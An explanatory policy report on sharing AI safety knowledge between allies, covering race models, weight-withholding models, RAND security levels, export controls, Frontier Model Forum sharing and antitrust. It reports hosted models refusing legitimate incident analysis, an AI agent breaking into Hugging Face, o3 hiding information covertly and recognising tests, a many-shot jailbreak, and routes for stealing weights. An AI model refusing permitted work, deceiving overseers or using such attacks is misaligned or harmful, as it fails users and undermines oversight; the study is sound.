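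Stafford and colleagues show how sharing a safety technique can increase risk through what economists call risk compensation. A state with a safer version of a powerful technology may deploy it when it would otherwise have waited, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Critics raised the same worry about sharing permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the cautious version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a side deploys it. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20%, neither side deploys anything while one is behind, and both deploy the cautious version if the one behind catches up. If a shared technique cuts the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16%, both sides deploy the most powerful version available to them at every stage, so each attempt has a 16% chance of disaster instead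 of 5% or none.

A small safety improvement reliably reduces risk only if the racers were already deploying their most powerful versions. Otherwise, it must be large enough to offset the bolder behaviour it encourages. The required improvement is larger when enmity is low, because friendlier racers start out more cautious and so have more caution to lose. This is an unwelcome result for allies, although the model's peak risk is also lower when enmity is low.

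The draft suggests that researchers could sometimes wait to share a technique until it is much more effective, or try to make a less powerful version safer. Waiting has a downside if the recipient is already deploying risky systems, as several AI developers are.

The model assumes that both sides know exactly how risky each version is, so it doesn't cover the discovery of an unknown flaw. But the same reasoning suggests that reporting a flaw would give a state a reason to hold back, for example if it had believed the risk was 16% and learned that it was 21%. The argument against sharing safety knowledge is therefore stronger for techniques that make a powerful system usable than for incident reports and test failures.

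### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The race models leave out criminals and other outsiders who might misuse published research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing a piece of AI research would help people who want to cause harm more than it helps people trying to prevent it.

Publishing research gives attackers little if they would have found the same thing anyway, and it helps defenders only if they can understand it and put a fix in place. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, since attackers may already know about it and a single patch can protect millions of users. Many website operators fixed the FREAK flaw within a week of its announcement.

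Shevlane and Dafoe argued that disclosing software vulnerabilities often helps defenders more than attackers, but that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. A method for imitating voices exploits people's trust in what they hear, which no patch can quickly fix. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on the finding and on who can act on it, so a general rule for or against publication would be too crude.

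### Who is delayed when a developer withholds weights?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models part of this argument mathematically. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model that people could use for attack or defence. The laboratory can keep the model behind controlled access, give selected defenders a copy before releasing the weights publicly, release the weights immediately with safeguards, or release them with minimal restrictions.

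Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies; opportunistic attackers, who misuse whatever is easy to get; and defenders, the many organisations that protect themselves. If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders can still steal them, copy the model's abilities through its answers or wait for a comparable model from someone else. Commey assumes that each of these two groups finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate, *λ*_S for the adversaries and *λ*_D for the defenders, that their searches are independent, and that a substitute is either good enough or useless.

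Withholding then gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over time exactly when

*λ*_S > *λ*_D.

Withholding delays defenders more than adversaries if adversaries find a substitute sooner. In Commey's illustrative baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are about 13 and 17 months. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would have given access to the remaining 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders.

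This inequality alone doesn't justify releasing weights. The model may be more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers rarely have a substitute, so they gain almost the full capability from a public release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Commey weighs these losses against the benefits of wider access in a comparison of total welfare.

Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they install protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at a rate *d* and the head start lasts *τ* years, the probability is

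*d* / (*d* + *λ*_S) × (1 − exp(−(*d* + *λ*_S)*τ*)).

With Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slow (*d* = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (*λ*_S = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely improve on that. An allied ministry that takes two years to act on early access therefore gains very little from it.

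The best policy in the baseline was early access for about 1.7 years followed by public release, but this narrowly beat immediate release with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. The table shows how often controlled access was best when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

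| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' speed relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |

These percentages are shares of the combinations Commey chose, not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrowing the input ranges reduced the share for controlled access to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%. Opportunistic misuse and the benefits of access mattered at least as much as the adversaries' speed, so a government that defends a restriction only by the delay it causes leaves out much of the calculation.

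### Do models of rivals apply to allies?

Two allied governments probably have low enmity. Stafford and colleagues, for example, think Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon. If enmity is low, Armstrong's formulas generally favour telling an ally how far ahead a developer is, and the usual argument for secrecy between rivals doesn't apply to allies.

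Low enmity between governments doesn't guarantee low enmity between companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games in which participants played governments and AI companies. Players usually formed national blocs, but the technology companies generally raced each other too. The companies often emphasised safety to governments while giving it lower priority internally. These findings are the impressions of the three people who ran the games, so they are weak evidence about real companies. They are still a reason not to assign low enmity to two developers just because they are in the same country.

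Allies also tend to deploy their own systems whichever of them is first, and each can cause an accident that harms the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a version of their model in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk as well as the winner's. Each team then takes fewer precautions, because some of the benefit goes to the other. If both teams contribute equally to the risk and neither knows its own or the other's capabilities, safety falls by up to 45% when enmity is 0.9, but by no more than 5% when it is 0.1. The drop is smaller at low enmity because friendly teams care about the other's success almost as much as their own.

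If two allies racing a hostile third party share everything, they are in effect one team, which leaves two teams in the race instead of three. With enmity and *μ* both at 1 and capabilities public, this lowers the chance of disaster in Armstrong's formula from 75% to 67%. The formula doesn't account for a merged team being stronger than either of its parts, or for enmity being lower within an alliance than outside it.

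None of the race models includes the risk of theft from an ally with weaker security, which is one of the main reasons for withholding weights from allies. Commey's early-access policy also doesn't account for leaks from the selected recipients. But theft is easy to add to the model, which sums the rates at which an adversary could get a substitute by different routes. If sharing the weights with an ally adds theft at a rate of 0.05 a year, an adversary whose rate was already 0.95 would wait an average of 365 days instead of about 384. An adversary with few other routes and a rate of only 0.05 would wait an average of 10 years instead of 20. An ally's weak security is therefore much more damaging for an AI model that nobody else is close to matching.

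### What has been measured

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions that their authors chose to explore how a race might work.

| Quantity | Evidence for its value |
|---|---|
| Enmity between teams | None; the authors choose it |
| Decisiveness of the race | None directly; Emery-Xu and colleagues look at how confident scientists and officials sounded |
| Chance that early deployment causes a disaster | None; the authors choose it |
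| Time an adversary needs to find a substitute | Only indirect, from the dates when developers release comparable models |
| Time defenders need to turn access into protection | None; Commey chooses it |
| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work | Individual incidents, with no measured rate |

The best indirect evidence on substitutes comes from the UK AI Security Institute. According to Commey, it reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months. But an adversary that steals a model doesn't have to wait for a public release, and a small hospital may be unable to run the new model even after it comes out.

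In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the material looked intended for hacking. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Allied governments could measure this problem fairly easily by recording how often hosted models refuse legitimate requests and how long it takes to install a fix after getting access. Enmity is much harder to measure, so a recommendation that depends on its exact value deserves little confidence.

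## Securing model weights and the first export control on them, 2023–2026

The safety of giving an ally a model's weights depends partly on how well the ally and the developer each guard their copies. In 2024 RAND published its scale of security levels for measuring how well weights are protected. In January 2025 the United States introduced the first export control on weights, which treated 18 allies more favourably than other countries. The government never enforced the control and removed it in November 2026.

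### How weights get out

At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks seem to have come through recipients rather than the developers' own servers, which is a reason for caution about sharing. But neither required sophisticated hacking, so tighter handling by the recipients might have prevented them.

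Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides the weights, a thief needs to know the model's architecture, the structure its developer chose before training, but can sometimes work this out from the weights.

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and seizing a data centre by force. Some are especially relevant when an ally holds a copy, such as looking for a second, less secure copy, going through a supplier, or recruiting somebody already authorised to use the weights. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger. They disagreed more about what the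 most capable states could do, partly because most such operations never become public.

RAND's estimates concern a single operation, but a determined state can try repeatedly. If each of ten independent attempts had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 65%.

### The five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their skills, money, staff and existing access. The first class is roughly one person with a few days and up to $1,000, and the fifth is about 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion. RAND defines a security level (SL) for each class. A site at SL3, for example, should be able to stop attackers in the first three classes.

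| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords, antivirus software and regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Multi-factor login, encrypted storage and staff training |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, access for few staff, and interfaces that let people run the model without copying it |
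| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Encryption of the weights even while the model is running, and tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, purpose-built hardware and close checks on suppliers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL3 to SL4 is large. Eight of the 38 routes are probably beyond criminals and insiders but open to states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those routes. States also spread the cost of their tools over many targets. A criminal might pay $500,000 for a flaw in a web browser, while an agency that already has one can reuse it for much less.

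The levels describe the site and the attacker, so they apply equally to a developer in California and a ministry in London. They don't cover training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five parallel levels for protecting those methods and identifies 44 ways to steal them. A visitor can learn some methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so a developer could guard its weights well and still let others learn how to build the next model.

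### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, so outsiders rely on partial evidence. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, although companies were increasingly confining them to data centres. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

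In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argued that this sort of security was far too weak and that the United States should treat its leading AI developers as strategic national assets. He pointed out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a developer that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will be too late to secure it properly. The article is an opinion piece, and its claim that Chinese agencies are very likely targeting AI developers is an inference from past Chinese espionage.

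More recent testimony supports him. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Irving's former job gave him a good view of the leading developers, but he did not name a company or a security level. His remark suggests that none of them had reached SL5, but it doesn't show whether a typical developer was closer to SL2 or SL4.

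Probably no developer has reached SL5, RAND's top security level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn that level into specific requirements for AI data centres, is only in its first revision.

### Limits on outgoing data

RAND notes that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes and that this makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A developer can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

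Suppose a model has *N* parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each takes *b* bits to store and the cap is *R* bits per second, copying all of them takes

*T* = *Nb* / *R*

seconds. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each has 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte.

| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 0.1 megabits per second | About 2.5 years |
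| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |
| 10 megabits per second | About 9 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours |

A thief can shorten these times by compressing the file. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts the 93 days to 46 and often makes the model only slightly worse.

A cap also has to be low enough that the developer can notice the theft before it finishes. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. If an intruder could copy data continuously for two years, the cap would have to be below about 0.13 megabits per second to prevent them from copying the whole 8-bit file.

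A tight cap on outgoing data is hard to reconcile with serving customers. A token of text takes about 32 bits, so one megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens per second. A service with a million simultaneous users would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who hid the weights in 1% of that traffic could copy them in less than six days. The developer can make such theft harder by capping each server separately and checking that the outgoing data looks like ordinary answers.

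A tight cap on outgoing data is much more practical for an unreleased model. An allied testing institute has few staff compared with the number of people who use a public service, so a developer could give it gated access through a low-bandwidth connection without adding much to the risk of theft. In May 2025 Anthropic announced preliminary limits on outgoing data as part of its new security standard, but it did not publish the rates.

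Capping the network connection does not stop somebody from carrying the weights out on a one-terabyte drive in their pocket. It also does little to prevent distillation, which uses answers that the developer deliberately sends out.

### The control on weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security set out new rules on AI exports in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, it would also have been the first American export control on model weights.

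The rule created a new entry on the bureau's control list, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to the text JD Supra quotes. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A developer with 30,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 96 days of training to reach the threshold. Exporting the covered weights to any country, including an ally, required a licence unless an exception applied.

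Published weights were exempt, which created the same incentive to publish as the general exemption for published information. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the rule with a short summary, the threshold was to rise as developers published more powerful models, since there is little point in guarding a closed model weaker than one anybody can download.

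The rule also covered the weights of models trained outside the United States, if the model was above the threshold and was trained on advanced chips covered by American export law. A British company that trained such a model in Britain could have needed permission from Washington to send it to a partner in Brazil. The same applied if a foreign developer compressed the model or trained it further.

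The main exception was for companies with headquarters in the United States or in one of 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Any parent company also had to have its headquarters in one of these places. The bureau chose places whose governments had measures to stop technology from reaching hostile countries and whose firms were likely to use AI in the allies' common interest.

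A qualifying company could hold the weights almost anywhere, but not in Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The storage facility had to comply with three paragraphs of the bureau's security guidelines for data centres, but it did not need formal approval. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with these paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule.

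The table shows how the rule would have treated the closed weights of a model above the threshold.

| Action | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An American developer sends the weights to a British company's data centre in London | No, if the storage meets the conditions |
| It sends them to the same company's data centre in Singapore | No, on the same conditions |
| It sends them to a Polish company in Warsaw | Yes |
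| It sends them to that company's subsidiary in London | Yes |
| It lets the Polish company query the model on American servers | No |
| It publishes the weights | No |

Because the rule did not restrict remote queries, allies outside the list could still have used and tested American models, but getting their own copies would have been harder. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the bureau also warned American cloud companies training models for the American subsidiaries of foreign firms that these customers might send the finished weights abroad.

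### From non-enforcement to rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told his staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The bureau said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and harmed relations with countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

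The complaint about second-tier status is understandable, because the list of favoured places left out 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, and 17 of the European Union's 27. Several American AI companies criticised the rule, while others supported it. Their public argument was mainly about chips, so the dispute is weak evidence of how allies would have reacted to a control on weights alone.

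Several news outlets and law firms reported in May 2025 that the government had rescinded the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, weights above the threshold remained on the control list, although the bureau had promised not to enforce the licence requirement.

The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026 through an interim final rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule removed ECCN 4E091 from the control list, along with several of the licence exceptions from 2025. The rule kept the worldwide reach of American controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the government acknowledges in the new rule that it had never enforced the old one. There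 is therefore no record of how many transfers to allies the licences would have delayed, or whether the storage conditions would have prevented any thefts.

The November rule put nothing similar in place of the control on weights. The government can still restrict a particular company's exports by letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. The new rule affects allies mainly as hosts of data centres. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA puts this limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. An allied data centre with Chinese customers may have to change its business, but the rule doesn't regulate where American or allied developers keep their own weights.

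### Are allies safe holders?

The bureau reasoned in 2025 that sending weights abroad carries some risk even if the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. A stolen copy can be sent anywhere in the world immediately. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly, but it warns that they are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations on its soil. A close ally may be unlikely to do this now, but a developer can't be sure of getting the weights back if that country's government changes.

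Alliance membership is also a crude measure of security. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to the Singaporean subsidiaries of three large Chinese companies. The Diffusion Rule would have addressed this problem for weights, because it considered where the parent company was headquartered. But ownership is a poor guide to whether a company can keep out hackers. The storage conditions were a better test than the list of countries because they concerned the site itself, and could have applied to a well-guarded facility in Warsaw as easily as to one in London.

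There are good reasons to let allies hold weights if their sites are secure. Foreign organisations may find uses that American ones miss, and American developers may need copies abroad to serve foreign customers quickly and reliably. Holding a copy also makes an ally less dependent on its supplier. The ally could reassure the developer by accepting inspections, or by using chips that can prove cryptographically what software they are running.

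Keeping model weights in the United States protects them only if American sites are secure, and Irving's assessment suggests that those sites could not withstand an attack by a hostile state. In an invented example, the developer has a 20% chance of losing the weights to theft in a given year and an ally has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, giving the ally a copy raises the combined chance of theft from 20% to 24%. If the developer matched the ally's security, the combined chance would be just under 10% even with the ally holding a copy. If a hostile state has already stolen the weights from an American developer, withholding them from Britain does not keep them from that state.

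This argument has limits. A site that can't keep out a state may still keep out criminals, and a careless ally could then give them their easiest way to steal the weights. The developer can also improve its own site's security later, but it may not be able to improve an ally's. An ally should therefore have to show that its security is at least as good as the developer's before receiving weights, and the developer should have to meet a serious standard too.

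US export law can impose security requirements on model weights stored abroad, but not on weights kept in the United States. Under the Diffusion Rule, a British data centre would have had to meet the Bureau of Industry and Security's storage conditions, while an American developer could have stored the same weights at home without meeting them.

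## How AI developers share safety findings, 2023–2026

Six American companies have agreed to share some safety findings privately, but outsiders know little about what they share. The best-documented exchange concerns Chinese developers copying American models, which threatens the companies' revenue as well as security.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most capable models. The Forum's announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories of information to be shared.

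| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses in a model or its safeguards | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples in the training data |
| Threats | Attempts to break into models or tamper with them | Likely attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control |

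The third category is the most commercially sensitive, because competitors can learn from it what a developer's newest model can do. In some of the race models, closely matched rivals take fewer precautions when they have that knowledge.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. A company may train its model on new examples to close a known safety gap, but it may not use what it learns to build a more capable product. That limit must be hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns which attacks get past a competitor's model also learns something about how the competitor trained it, and can't forget that when planning the next product.

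In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. By then, its members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used what they shared to write guidance on prompts that have both legitimate and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. In May it said that the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

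Outsiders can't check any of this because the Forum has not published the text of the agreement, the number of reports, any example of a flaw that a member fixed because of a report, or how long members usually take to tell the others about a flaw they discover. Members may be sharing their most serious failures, or mainly things they were about to publish anyway. In the two specific examples in its announcement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about material that members published, namely jailbreaks from Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI. The Forum could release the number of reports and the usual delay without giving attackers anything useful.

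The members are all American companies, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France and allied governments are outside the agreement. Presumably, a member that finds a flaw itself can still warn Mistral about it, but can't pass on what another member told it in confidence. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers first and is exploring what it could share with governments.

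### Sharing information about distillation

Companies often distil their own models by training smaller, cheaper versions on the larger models' answers. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service, a practice American companies call adversarial distillation.

The copy can acquire many of the original's abilities without its safeguards. Some safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the original developer's servers and never appear in the answers. The copier can also delete any refusals from the answers before training on them. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told Congress that such copying gives a rival state stronger AI sooner, and that criminals get it too if the copier publishes the weights.

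In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to share information about distillation attempts, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Sharing this helps because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts and several companies. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and counted about 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The pattern is much easier to see if a second company has already linked some of the accounts to one organisation.

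The companies have a large commercial interest in stopping unauthorised distillation. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate it costs billions of dollars a year in lost profit. The companies have not shown how much of China's progress depends on it. A developer also risks little by telling a competitor about a common adversary, whereas disclosing a dangerous failure in its own product could be embarrassing and expensive. Cooperation on distillation is therefore weak evidence that developers would share information about such failures.

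Exchanging information has not stopped the copying either. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers turned to Google's models because Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs harder to copy. If its unnamed sources are right, Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences shifted the risk to Google, even though all three companies were exchanging information.

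### Why findings stay private

Competition is the most obvious reason for developers to withhold safety findings. News of a flaw may drive customers to another supplier, and the fix may itself be valuable if it makes the model more reliable.

Developers also worry about being sued or fined. If a company tells a competitor that its model has a dangerous flaw, and the flaw later hurts somebody, the message is evidence that the company knew. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, liability or competitive harm. It therefore asks regulators not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum's members benefit from this advice, since they would be the ones reporting. The advice is still reasonable for near misses, which companies might otherwise stop mentioning, but it is much less persuasive when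 a model has broken into somebody else's computers, because the victim needs to know.

Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on which security information companies may exchange under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily give the government might become public. Export control matters even between Forum members because Google DeepMind is based in London.

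Finally, a finding may help attackers if it leaks, and the Forum intends to keep some of its tools private for this reason.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most collaborations by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak does not restrain trade. But if several developers agree to delay releasing better models, customers get those models later than they would have under competition.

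American officials addressed a similar problem in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that their statement concerned technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or business plans. Reports of model flaws fit this description fairly well, but discussions of unreleased capabilities or launch dates do not. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and according to the commentary *The "Safety" Cartel*, they had not replaced them by mid-2026.

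On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of more capable models. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulations would keep new competitors out, while an exemption would let the established companies coordinate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies,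 but it is also the kind of developer in an allied country that a private arrangement between them would leave out.

Ferguson's objection applies strongly to an agreed slowdown but rather weakly to exchanging safety findings. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thought genuine safety work was already legal. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance. In April, when Semafor asked his predecessor, Omeed Assefi, about the exchange on distillation, Assefi would say only that his staff monitored such things (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

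The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to antitrust experts for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering was unsafe. The Court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would be making a rather similar argument.

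Guidance from the agencies wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, a group of AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the complaint relies on the essay and on other executives' public support for it. Public support is weak evidence of an agreement. But plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to say less to its competitors than the law allows. Existing law gives research collaborations only partial protection against such damages, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

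Updating the 2014 statement to name jailbreaks, incident reports and test methods would probably remove most of the legal doubt about sharing findings. It would not settle whether competitors may agree to slow down, but that question need not be settled before they warn each other about flaws.

### What sharing a finding would reveal

Some findings reveal much more than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of cooperating on safety research. Cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give somebody a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then considers four areas of research.

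| Area | What sharing could reveal or allow | Safer ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as confirming how much computing power a training run used | Details of chips and data centre security; a hidden way to fake compliance | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find faults |
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an incident | Very little, since they mostly record what everyone knows; a participant may steer them to its own advantage | Avoid detailed national security practices |
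| Infrastructure, such as testing software or shared computers | Details of existing national systems; computing power for harmful projects | Share general testing software |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can or will do | Ways to get the best performance from a model; knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks | Start with less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals such as the United States and China could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Allies have less to fear from each other's progress or from sabotage, so the case for sharing should be stronger in all four areas, although competing companies may still be reluctant to help each other catch up. The same four risks are useful for judging individual findings.

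In April 2024 Anthropic described a jailbreak that fills a long prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions. After enough of these, models from several developers tended to answer a real harmful question at the end of the prompt. Sharing this discovery gives anyone who can copy the prompt a way to cause harm, and it does not help anybody build a better model. Anthropic told researchers at other companies before publishing it, which gave them a chance to prepare. With a more dangerous jailbreak, the developer could send working prompts only to the people testing a fix.

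Sharing a training method that reduces deception carries almost the opposite risks. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported that they had trained models to consider written rules against deception before acting. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. Part of the improvement may have come from the trained model recognising more often that it was being tested. Such a method is of little use to criminals, but it could make a competitor's product more trustworthy and so more attractive to customers. In the race models, a partial fix might also encourage a developer to deploy a risky system sooner. Between allies, though, the main reason to withhold such a fix is commercial, which is a poor reason to leave an ally's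 models deceiving their users.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to share because the questions may be sensitive. In 2025 a group of researchers tested models on practical problems in virology. The o3 model answered about 44% correctly, compared with about 22% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. The researchers published the results but not the full set of questions, which they offered to AI developers privately. The questions could show an attacker which problems are worth solving, and somebody deliberately building a dangerous model could aim for a high score. An ally can learn most of what it needs from the score and a general description of the method, but specialists who want to repeat the test, including those at government institutes, also need the questions.

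### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company let the other query its models remotely, without sharing the weights, and relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. They published their results together on 27 August.

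| Tester | Main results |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Claude models were good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but jailbreaks worked on them more often than on o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy they refused up to 70% of questions, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors. |
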